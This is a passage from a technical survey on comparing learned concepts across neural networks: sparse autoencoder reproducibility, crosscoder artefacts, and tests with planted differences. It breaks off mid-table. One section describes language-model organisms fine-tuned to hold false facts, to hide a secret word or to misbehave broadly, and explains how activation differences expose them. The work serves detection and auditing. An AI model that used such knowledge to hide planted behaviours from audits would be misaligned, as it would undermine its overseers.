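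The comparison in the first row mainly tests the software. When Lan and colleagues compared SAEs with themselves, matching layers scored 0.99 to 1 on all their measures. A clearly lower value would have pointed to a mistake, such as misaligned tokens.

### Two dictionaries from one model

Changing the SAE seed causes the largest drop in the table, and other studies have found larger ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the starting weights.

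The Hungarian algorithm paired the latents one to one, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each, and as an orphan otherwise. Only 42% were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Adding SAEs trained with other seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Unmatched latents were on average harder to interpret than shared ones, but some had good explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and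 fired on short fragments inside longer words. An analyst who saw only these two SAEs and believed they came from different models could easily have reported the citation latent as exclusive to one model.

The overlap between seeds depends heavily on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for SAEs that use an L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents, than for TopK SAEs. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents per token, and rose with longer training.

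Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the effect for individual latents. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and computed how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the other 95, counting a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 as a reappearance. They called latents stable if they reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs and unstable if they did so in at most 5%. These are some of the results for dictionaries of 16,384 latents:

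| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

The L1 penalty gives the most reproducible latents but the worst reconstruction. Longer training did not remove the instability. In the main TopK setting, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

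These differences mean that a ceiling from one study cannot be used in another. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on text from the Pile and found that 58% of latents matched across seeds for Llama 3.2 1B but only 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. The match rate also depended on the training text. For Pythia 2.8B, it was 29% for SAEs trained on text the model had generated and 13% for SAEs trained on a collection of instructions.

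Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had convincing explanations. This complicates the earlier comparison, in which Lan and colleagues found almost no similarity between a trained Pythia and its randomised copy. If SAEs on the same random network do not match each other, they would probably not match SAEs on a trained network either, whatever the two networks have in common.

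### Similar test scores, different latents

An SAE can pass the usual quality tests long before its latents become reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data came close to the reference on reconstruction and single-latent probing, and sometimes beat it on probing. The same held for a test that removes the latents tied to one class and checks whether other classes are affected.

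The latents themselves agreed much less. The table shows the results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The second column gives the share of latents that had the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings, and the third gives the share that also had both cosines above 0.7.

| Training tokens | Same partner | Same partner and cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
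| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Having the same partner in both pairings is weak evidence of a shared concept. In one example with medium cosine similarities, a latent for words about cancer and other diseases was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

Benchmark noise may explain part of the contrast. Chanin's audit found that some SAE benchmarks are too noisy to detect small differences, so an SAE that scores close to the reference may not be equally good. But this noise cannot explain why so few latents match. A comparison of two models therefore needs its own reproducibility check, even if both SAEs have excellent benchmark scores.

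The experiment varied the amount of data, so its figures are not an upper limit on agreement between SAEs that differ only in seed. The SAEs may also have had the same starting weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the two latents have the same position in their dictionaries (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507), which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent. Separately initialised SAEs might agree less than these did.

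Shared starting weights can also inflate matches between public SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs were initialized with the same seed. They suspect that this helped Balagansky and colleagues match latents across neighbouring layers. The same could happen when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, so the SAEs for the two models should have different seeds.

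Two latents with a high cosine similarity may not do the same thing. Li removed matched latents and compared the effects on the model's output, and recommends reporting how many pairs pass this test alongside how many have a high cosine. In DINOv2, the share that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Gerasimov and colleagues found that instability also tends to decrease with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, so a ceiling measured at one layer may not hold for another.

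### Retraining the model as well

A ceiling from a single model includes the randomness of the extraction but not that of training the model. Retraining vision models is relatively cheap, and Kondapaneni and colleagues did so for RSVC. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, from scratch on photographs of birds, and compared it with four variants:

- A copy with a different seed had highly similar concepts.
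- A network that had never seen 169 classes of waterbirds had only slightly more dissimilar concepts, although its accuracy on the full set of birds was 25% instead of 34%.
- A network trained on both birds and cars had many more dissimilar concepts.
- A network trained first on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and then on birds differed most.

The order is roughly as expected, which is some evidence that RSVC's scores respond to real differences between models. The waterbird result suggests that the scores can also miss a change that affects accuracy.

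Kondapaneni and colleagues also compared DINO and MAE, two vision transformers pretrained on unlabelled images by different methods and then fine-tuned on birds. Their average similarity was 0.80, and it stayed at 0.80 when both were fine-tuned again with a new seed. Two DINO models with different fine-tuning seeds scored 0.89, which is a better baseline than 1 for judging whether DINO and MAE differ. However, both DINO models started from the same pretrained weights, so 0.89 is probably too high a baseline for models pretrained separately.

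RSVC's same-model score measures how well a network's concepts can be predicted from that network's own activations. It is a different kind of ceiling, because it shows how well the regression can do when the activations certainly contain the information. The score uses only one dictionary and one network, so it doesn't include the randomness of concept extraction or training.

Lan and colleagues report two seed comparisons for language models, with very different scores. One is the average of 0.376 mentioned earlier. In the other, two SAEs trained with different seeds on a one-layer model of children's stories scored 0.73, and removing latents that fired on full stops and padding raised the score to 0.94. Neither comparison gives the right ceiling for their main comparisons between models, because those used different, public SAEs.

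### Why an unmatched concept is not a unique one

Suppose an analyst extracts 131,072 concepts from each of two models and finds a match for 25% of the first model's concepts, which leaves 98,304 unmatched. The analyst then trains a second SAE on the first model, and only 30% of the concepts match between that model's two SAEs. The 98,304 unmatched concepts therefore can't all be counted as unique to the first model, because about 91,750 would have no match even if the second model were an exact copy.

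Comparing the two models leaves only about 6,550 more concepts unmatched than comparing two seeds does, or 5% of the dictionary. That number is an estimate of how much the models differ beyond the randomness of extraction, but it does not identify the concepts responsible, because the 25% that match across models need not be a subset of the 30% that match across seeds.

The analyst could train several SAEs on each model to find candidates for unique concepts. The first model's SAEs show which of its concepts reappear reliably, and only these are worth looking for in the second model. Suppose 40,000 concepts each have a 95% chance of reappearing in a new SAE. Even if the models were identical, a single SAE on the second model would miss about 2,000 of them by chance. With two independent SAEs, about 100 would be missing from both, and with three, about 5 would be missing from all of them.

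This assumes that extraction works equally well on both models. It also excludes every concept that reappears less reliably, which may include some real differences. Joint methods such as crosscoders avoid the matching step but can produce false exclusive concepts for other reasons.

### Reporting a score between floor and ceiling

A score is easiest to interpret next to both reference points. In the example, the analyst could write that 25% of concepts matched between the models, compared with 1% after shuffling the inputs and 30% between seeds. The position between the two is

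r = (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

which gives (25 − 1)/(30 − 1), or 0.83. On its own, this number can mislead in several ways.

A low ceiling can make two models look almost identical. Suppose the ceiling is 11%, as for Llama 3.1 8B in the study by Cho and colleagues, the floor is 1%, and two models match on 10% of their concepts. Then r is 0.90, which means that the method can hardly distinguish the two models from two runs on the same model. It does not mean that the models share 90% of their concepts, because the method found a partner for only a tenth of them.

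When the floor and ceiling are close together, small errors can change r a lot. With a floor of 2% and a ceiling of 6%, a score of 5% gives an r of 0.75. An error of one percentage point in the score would change r to 0.50 or 1.00.

The choice of ceiling also depends on the claim. If the floor is close to zero, the Pythia–Mamba score of 0.74 is 91% of the ceiling for a new SAE seed and 97% of the ceiling for a new model seed. The model-seed ceiling is the right comparison for a claim about architecture, because any two separately trained models differ in their seeds, while the SAE-seed ceiling is more suitable for a claim about how these two particular models differ.

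For single concepts, subtracting one correlation from the other is safer than dividing. A latent with a best correlation of 0.10 in the retrained model and 0.15 in Mamba would get a ratio of 1.5, although it has no good match in either. Wang and colleagues subtracted the two correlations for every latent. Simple latents, such as those that fire on a single word, match more easily than complex ones in both comparisons, and subtraction also corrects for this.

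The difference was close to zero for over 60% of Pythia's latents, and Wang and colleagues concluded that these latents are consistently present in both architectures. But latents that match badly in both comparisons also have a difference close to zero, so the conclusion is too strong for them. Wang and colleagues also report that latents with a best correlation below about 0.2 are mostly uninterpretable. The stronger evidence for shared concepts is that more than 30% of Pythia's latents matched a Mamba latent with a correlation above 0.95.

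### When one concept becomes several

Some of the disagreement between dictionaries comes from splitting and merging, as with the hull and the mast in the boat example. Suppose one SAE has a single latent for dogs, which fires on a share p of the inputs, always with the same strength, and another SAE splits these inputs evenly among k latents. The correlation between the dog latent and each of its parts is then

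√((1 − p)/(k − p))

When one dictionary's latent for a rare concept is split evenly in the other dictionary, its correlation with each part is about 0.71 for two parts, 0.58 for three and 0.50 for four. With a cut-off of 0.7, a two-way split only just counts as a match, and a three-way split makes all four latents (the original and its three parts) look exclusive to their own dictionary. One-to-one matching leaves one part without a partner even in a two-way split. Uneven splits can produce one good match and one leftover. For example, if 80% of the inputs go to one part and 20% to the other, the correlations are about 0.89 and 0.45.

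Allowing several latents to share a partner helps little. Gerasimov and colleagues compared one-to-one matching with taking each latent's nearest neighbour, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%. Both methods require a single latent in the other dictionary to be similar enough, so neither can match a concept that is spread over several latents.

Dictionaries can also differ without any clear split. Suppose one SAE has three perpendicular concept vectors. Another SAE could have three different perpendicular vectors in the same three-dimensional space, each with cosines of 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33 to the original three. No pair would reach a cosine of 0.7, even though every vector in one set is a weighted sum of the vectors in the other.

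Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. In GPT-2, the subspace spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other SAEs well.

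This is a plausible reason why many concepts fail to match, but it does not show that any particular unmatched concept is present in the other dictionary. The unstable latents occupy a large space, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The authors do not claim that the mechanism explains every unstable latent. They also found that unstable latents matter less individually, since removing them harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

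RSVC's regression avoids much of the problem. It uses all of the other network's activations, so it can add up the parts of a split concept or rotate one set of vectors into another.

The same flexibility can hide real differences. Kondapaneni and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 concept for volleyball players in action, often with their hands near the net. The regression from ResNet-18 imitated it by combining units that responded to nets, to balls in the air and to athletes in gyms. The imitation was poor enough to reveal the difference. With a richer set of related units, the regression could have predicted the concept well even if ResNet-18 never combined these features. A high score therefore shows that the other network contains the information needed to predict the concept, but not that it has the same concept.

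The score also depends on the penalty λ. A higher λ lowers the similarity, so changing λ can make two networks look more or less alike. Regression therefore needs its own reference points at the same λ, with a same-model score as the ceiling and the score of a regression from an untrained network as the floor. That floor may be high, since probes on random networks can predict properties such as sentiment better than chance.

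## Testing on models with a known difference

A method that never reports anything passes every null baseline, because it finds no matches in shuffled data and no differences between two copies of one model. Showing that a method can also detect real differences requires models with a known difference. Researchers rarely know the true differences between two models, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) notes, so they plant one, usually by training one of the two models on altered data.

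Two rates describe the outcome:

detection rate = planted differences found / all planted differences

false-alarm rate = pairs with nothing planted but a reported difference / all pairs with nothing planted

Neither rate means much alone, because a method that never reports a difference scores 0% on both, and one that always reports every possible difference scores 100% on both. Even a method with good rates can raise mostly false alarms when hidden changes are rare. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 model updates contain a hidden change, a method with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would find 8 of the 10 changes but also raise 99 false alarms. Only about 7% of its alarms would be real.

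### A pink square in bird photographs

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RSVC by planting a concept in one of two image classifiers. They trained two ResNet-18 networks from scratch on bird photographs and added a pink square, 20 by 20 pixels, at a random position in some of them. For the first network, S, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of a single species, the common eider, so it helped to identify that species. For the second, N, the square appeared on half of the photographs of every species, so it gave no information about the species and N should have learned to ignore it.

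Every eider in the test photographs came with a pink square. RSVC can still separate the square from the bird because it cuts each photograph into 16 patches, only some of which show the square. One of S's eider concepts had the square in all its top patches. The regression from N's activations could not predict this concept, with a correlation of about zero, and confused the square with plain background. It predicted two other eider concepts very well, one for black and white plumage and one for water. Both networks had an accuracy of about 34%, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

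The experiment shows that RSVC can find a concept that one network uses and another does not, without rating everything else as different too. But this is a single success, and a method that finds only 5% of such differences would have a 5% chance of passing the same test. The evidence on false alarms is also limited, because it covers only two of the other nine concepts for one species. The experiment also did not include a pair of networks without a planted difference.

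The square was also easy to find because it always had the same colour and size, and the researchers knew which species to examine. An analyst without this knowledge would have to go through the lowest-scoring concepts of every species. Many unrelated concepts might also score near zero, so the square's rank in that list would better measure how useful RSVC is.

N may still have information about the square when the score is near zero. With the penalty used here (λ = 0.1) and standardised data, the lasso gives every column zero weight if none has a correlation above 0.05 with the concept. If 512 uncorrelated columns each had a correlation of 0.04 with the concept, they would together explain about 80% of its variance, but the regression would still explain none of it. A near-zero score therefore rules out a strong signal in a few columns, but not a weak signal spread over many.

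Deliberately introducing one difference between two networks can create others. When Kondapaneni and colleagues compared a network trained on birds alone with one trained on birds and cars, they found the expected car concepts in the second network, such as the racing stripe of a Shelby Mustang. But the bird network's concepts also became harder to predict from the other network. An unexpected difference in such a pair may therefore be real, and counting it as a false alarm could understate the method's accuracy.

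### Digits and birds in the RDX tests

The RDX paper by Kondapaneni and colleagues contains more planted differences, but its first test compares early and late checkpoints of the small digit classifier mentioned earlier, which was trained only on the digits 3, 5 and 8. The researchers knew only that the later checkpoint was more accurate (98% against 94%). RDX showed that the early checkpoint grouped 3s, 5s and 8s written in a similar style, while the later one grouped difficult 3s together and difficult 5s together. It showed no such group of 8s. This fits a separate check, in which classifiers trained on the two checkpoints agreed on 98% of the 8s but only 95% of the 3s and 5s.

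For the other digit tests, the researchers changed the training labels. One network learned to label every 5 as a 3, and another to label every 9 as a 4, so each should mix up those two digits. Two other networks saw both normal digits and digits flipped upside down. One learned to give flipped digits their usual labels, and the other to give them new labels. Only the network with the usual labels should place normal and flipped digits together, and RDX showed that it mixed normal and flipped 6s, 7s and 9s. The network with new labels had clean groups of 3s, flipped 2s and flipped 5s. A similar pair of networks learned digits flipped from left to right.

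The bird tests used a model that scores each photograph on 112 human-defined concepts and predicts the species from these scores. Each test treated the scores as the activation and deleted one of them: spotted wings, a yellow back, a yellow crown, an eyebrow marking or a duck-like shape. RDX's image grids showed mostly spotted birds when the score for spotted wings was included, but mixed birds with and without spots when it was deleted.

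RDX did well in these tests, but there were few unrelated differences it could have picked out instead. In the bird tests, the two representations are identical apart from the deleted score, so any change in which photographs are close together must come from that deletion. The digit networks all used the same random seed, and the two checkpoints came from a single training run. None of the tests therefore shows whether RDX can find a planted difference among the many accidental ones between separately trained networks.

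The grids can also be harder to read than the results suggest. When the researchers deleted the score for a yellow back, the model at first seemed to group colourful birds better. A closer look showed that it was mixing yellow-headed birds that had black backs with black-headed birds that had yellow backs. An analyst who did not know about the deletion might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Why the other methods missed the differences

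The RDX paper ran the same tests with NMF, k-means clustering and SAEs. In the digit tests, each method produced three image grids per network. In the best result the paper mentions for NMF or k-means, two of the six grids were related to the planted difference. For the birds without the spotted-wing score, a variant of NMF showed yellow birds, seabirds and black birds for both representations.

All three methods describe one network at a time and leave the comparison to the user. When two networks are similar, their top images can be nearly identical, as in the NMF grids for the two digit checkpoints. The top images for one NMF concept were 5s in both checkpoints, and the only difference was a decline in its weaker response to 3s and 8s in the later one. K-means shows the images closest to the centre of each cluster, which both checkpoints already handle confidently.

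The SAE grids did differ between the checkpoints, but they made the early, worse network look better organised. The early checkpoint's grids showed mostly 3s, while one of the later checkpoint's grids mixed 5s and 8s. Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute this to random variation in what an SAE learns, which is plausible given how much SAEs differ between seeds.

However, the comparison put the SAEs at a disadvantage. They had only three or five latents, one for each grid, whereas the SAEs in other studies have thousands. The user also had to compare the grids by eye, without a match score. The tests show that looking at two sets of top images side by side is a poor way to find small differences. The paper did not test RSVC or a large SAE with a proper matching step, so the results do not show that either would fail.

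### The binary success rate

To compare the methods by number, the RDX paper introduces the binary success rate (BSR). For every pair of images in a grid that is meant to show a concept of model 1, it checks whether the two images are closer in model 1 than in model 2:

BSR = image pairs with r₁ < r₂ / all image pairs in the grids

Here r₁ and r₂ are the same neighbour ranks that RDX uses. RDX had a higher BSR than the other methods in every experiment, but the score favours it by design. RDX searches for groups of images with strongly negative G, and G is negative exactly when r₁ is smaller than r₂. The other methods choose their images without information about the second model.

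A high BSR also does not mean that a method found the planted difference. Two versions of RDX, one based on ranks and one on rescaled distances, had similar BSRs of 0.82 and 0.88 when comparing an ordinary digit network with one that calls every 5 a 3. But in one direction of the comparison, all three grids from the rank version showed cleanly grouped 3s, as they should, while the distance version produced one such grid and two unrelated ones.

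The score can also give false alarms. If two networks differ only in their random seed, some images will be closer together in one network than in the other by chance. RDX would select these images and could get a high BSR even though no difference was planted. Choosing the images with one pair of networks and computing the BSR on retrained copies would show whether the difference is stable.

Kondapaneni and colleagues warn against optimising the BSR directly and say researchers should always look at the images too. But they chose RDX's setting γ by its BSR on one comparison from each group of experiments. This probably explains little of RDX's lead, since every version they tried beat the other methods. When the difference is planted, the labels allow a more direct score. In the flipped-digit test, for instance, one could count the grids that mix normal and flipped digits.

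### Artificial data with every feature known

A planted difference reveals one true concept in a network and leaves the rest unknown. With artificial activations, researchers know all of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses 3,200 features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. Every artificial activation is a weighted sum of the few features that happen to be active:

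x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. On average, 20 features are active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, so their settings matched the data exactly.

In the more realistic version of the test, some features were thousands of times more frequent than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

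This test uses only one set of activations, but it implies a limit for comparisons. Suppose two models differ in one feature, chosen at random from the 3,200, and an analyst extracts a dictionary from each model. If the SAE recovers 8% of the features, the analyst has about an 8% chance of finding the one that differs, or 43% with TopK. The chance is lower for a rare feature, and a hidden change in behaviour may well depend on one.

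Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simple data, because its frozen versions scored about as well as the trained one on real activations. That inference is weak, since they argue in the same paper that these scores cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features.

The data are also unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine of nearly 0.4 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created a larger test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where that cosine is about 0.15. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would be about as crowded as this test if it had a billion features. The test's features are also correlated, and some form hierarchies, so that a feature for golden retrievers can be active only when the one for dogs is.

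SAEs did better on these data, but not perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it and computed the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, at about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.97 on the most frequent features, so the activations contain more information than the SAEs extract. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions improved these SAEs' reconstruction but worsened their feature recovery.

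Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its best latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK and measured recovery differently, so it is unclear which type is best for finding differences. In both studies, good reconstruction was weak evidence of how many features an SAE had found.

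Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their artificial data may not match real models. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, and some concepts may not be single directions. They therefore regard their benchmark as a minimum requirement. An SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model, and passing the benchmark doesn't guarantee that it will.

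### Whether planted differences are too easy

In language models, researchers usually plant a difference by fine-tuning on a narrow topic. The resulting models are called model organisms, and they may be much easier to analyse than ordinary model updates. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (October 2025) examined 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had been trained on harmful advice, which made them misbehave more generally, six were trained to hide a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

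The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations across the texts, then translated these averages into words. Depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were related to the planted topic. When the researchers added the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general topic for 91% of the fine-tuned models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the two models.

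Minder and colleagues explain the trace as overfitting. Every fine-tuning example is about the same topic, so the model can reduce its error by constantly shifting its activations towards that topic. To test this, they reset the activations along the direction of the shift to their original values. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. In the third, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than when they reset other directions.

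Broader fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, left little or no such trace. A method that finds all the planted differences in narrow model organisms may therefore be detecting a constant shift that most real updates do not have. This concern applies to *Delta-Crosscoder*, which found the planted change in all 10 model organisms of the same four types. This result makes a detection rate below about 74% implausible, but only for changes of this kind. It also can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because all ten pairs contained a planted change.

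Ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow changes, which is why Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues developed Delta-Crosscoder. A crosscoder has a limited number of active latents per token, and training allocates them to whatever reduces the reconstruction error most. A small shift contributes little to that error on any one token, but it stands out when researchers average over thousands of texts. Subtraction can therefore easily find a planted difference that is hard for a crosscoder to find, so a test should include subtraction as a baseline.

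Minder and colleagues also found that mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data makes the task harder. One ordinary text for every ten on the planted topic was enough to weaken the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, their agents no longer identified the topic reliably. However, the model may then learn the planted fact less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model's belief in the false fact also weakened.

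### What a more demanding test needs

Researchers should plant differences of several sizes. In the pink-square experiment, the square could appear on 70%, 40%, 20% or 10% of the eiders, and for a language model the researchers could vary the amount of ordinary text. These tests would show the smallest difference that a method finds reliably, which is more informative than a single success. For each size, researchers should also check that the model has learned the difference. For instance, they could add the square to photographs of other birds and see whether the network mistakes them for eiders. If it does not, a method that reports no difference may be right.

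Each pair should also contain several planted concepts, including rare ones, with some in one model and some in the other. Otherwise a method can succeed by reporting only the most obvious difference. People interpreting the output should not know what the researchers planted, since the example of the yellow backs shows how much that knowledge can help.

To measure false alarms, researchers need pairs of networks with no planted difference. The networks in each pair should be trained separately with different seeds, because identical copies would be too easy a test. Researchers also need many pairs. If a method raises no false alarm on 20 pairs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, and it takes 59 pairs without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 5%. This is practical for small networks. RDX needs about 33 seconds for 5,000 images, so 59 comparisons would take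 roughly half an hour, plus the time to train the networks.

Other fields already run tests of this kind. *DiffSpot* (2026) measures whether AI models notice small changes between two screenshots of a web page. It covers 13 types of change at three levels of difficulty, with 100 examples of each combination, plus 500 unchanged pairs. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), on audits of language models, uses datasets built from real model answers. It plants known effects in some of them and none in others, where any reported effect is therefore a false alarm.

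The scoring method also needs a test. Chanin's evaluation of SAE benchmarks on artificial data included a perfect dictionary made from the true features and three deliberately damaged dictionaries. A test with planted differences could likewise score a list of exactly the planted concepts and a list of random concepts. If the random list scores nearly as well, the score cannot show which methods work.

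## Concepts that only appear to belong to one model

Planted differences test whether a method finds concepts that really are exclusive to one model. A method can also wrongly report a shared concept as exclusive. This error is best documented for crosscoders, where researchers have traced it to how a crosscoder learns its dictionary.

### From vector lengths to a label

The relative decoder norm R compares the lengths of a latent's two output vectors, one per model. If a latent's vector has length 2.0 for a chat model and 0.3 for the base model, then R = 2.0/(2.0 + 0.3) = 0.87. In their tests on artificial data, Jiralerspong and Bricken count a latent as exclusive if R is above 0.8, so this one would qualify. It would not qualify under the cut-off of 0.95 that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use.

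Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use another formula:

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Latents with a Δ of at least 0.9 are classed as "chat-only", and those with a Δ between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. The example latent has a Δ of about 0.93, so it is chat-only. A count of exclusive latents therefore means little without the formula for Δ and the cut-off.

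The lengths also depend on the scale of the activations. If the chat model's activations are 1.5 times as large as the base model's, a perfectly shared latent gets an R of 0.60 and a Δ of 0.67, which is outside the range for shared latents. Minder and colleagues observed such a shift for Gemma 2 2B, whose chat version has larger activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale both models' activations to the same median length before training.

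A base vector of length zero means only that the crosscoder does not use this latent to rebuild the base model's activations. The base model may still have the concept, and Minder and colleagues identified two ways this happens.

### Complete shrinkage

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty that adds λ · f · (‖d_chat‖ + ‖d_base‖) to the loss for each active latent, where f is the latent's activation and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Adding the two lengths separately produces exclusive latents. If the lengths are 1 and 0.1, removing the shorter vector lowers their sum from 1.1 to 1. An ordinary SAE trained on both activations joined end to end would instead penalise the joint length √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, so removing the shorter vector would reduce the penalty by only a twentieth as much.

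The same pressure can remove a vector that the base model needs. Suppose that a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, always on the same inputs. With the activation fixed at 1, training looks for the lengths x and y that minimise

(1 − x)² + (0.4 − y)² + λ(x + y)

The solution is x = 1 − λ/2 and y = 0.4 − λ/2, with negative values set to zero. Without a penalty, the lengths are 1 and 0.4, and R is 0.71. With λ = 0.4, they are 0.8 and 0.2, and R rises to 0.80. With λ = 0.8, they are 0.6 and 0, so R is 1 and the concept looks exclusive to the chat model. The base model's activations are the same in all three cases, but in the third the concept is left in the base model's reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the crosscoder does not rebuild.

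### Latent decoupling

In the second failure, the crosscoder learns a separate latent for each model instead of a shared one. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same vector of length 1 but use it on slightly different inputs. The concept is active in both models on 60 inputs, only in the chat model on 20, and only in the base model on another 20.

Suppose a concept is active in both the chat and base models on 60 inputs, only in the chat model on another 20, and only in the base model on another 20. The most informative dictionary would have one shared latent for the 60 inputs and one exclusive latent for each group of 20. Its L1 penalty, leaving out the factor λ, is 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160. But two latents, one with only a chat vector and one with only a base vector, reconstruct the activations equally well. Each fires on 80 inputs, so the penalty is again 160, and the dictionary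 has room for another latent. The "chat-only" latent is misleading, because the concept is also active in the base model on 60 of its 80 inputs, or 75%.

Minder and colleagues found some evidence of this in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. In 109 cases, the vector of a chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector of a base-only latent. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so the models seem to represent some concepts in the same way but use them on different occasions. This is a real difference between the models, but it doesn't mean that one of them lacks the concept. These pairs can explain only about 3% of the 3,176 chat-only latents. In other cases, several base latents may reconstruct the concept together.

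### The latent scaling test

To check a chat-only latent, Minder and colleagues take its chat vector and ask how much of it is present in the base model's activations on the inputs where the latent fires. They look for the number β_base that minimises

Σ ‖β · f(x) · d_chat − a_base(x)‖²

where a_base(x) is the base model's activation for input x. The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives β_chat, and the result is the ratio

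ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The minimum has a simple formula, β = Σ f(x) · (d · a(x)) / (‖d‖² · Σ f(x)²), so the test doesn't require training the crosscoder further. For a concept that is either present or absent, β is proportional to its strength times the share of the latent's firings on which it is present. The decoupled latent above would have ν = 0.75, and the shrunken one would have ν = 0.4.

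Two more ratios distinguish decoupling from shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions in place of the activations, and the error ratio uses what is left of the activations after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. In the decoupling example, the reconstruction ratio is 0.75 and the error ratio is 0, because the base-only latent already reconstructs the concept. In the shrinkage example, they are 0 and 0.4, because nothing reconstructs it. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as truly chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2, so both examples fail.

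They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which has no length penalty and so doesn't constantly push vectors to be shorter. It keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, so that a fixed number fire per input on average. It also favours the three-latent solution in the example, which needs 100 active entries for the 100 inputs, while the two-latent solution needs 160.

The table shows how many latents each type of crosscoder marked as exclusive to the fine-tuned model (Δ of at least 0.9), and how many of these were false (a ratio above 0.6).

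| Fine-tuned model | L1: marked exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: marked exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
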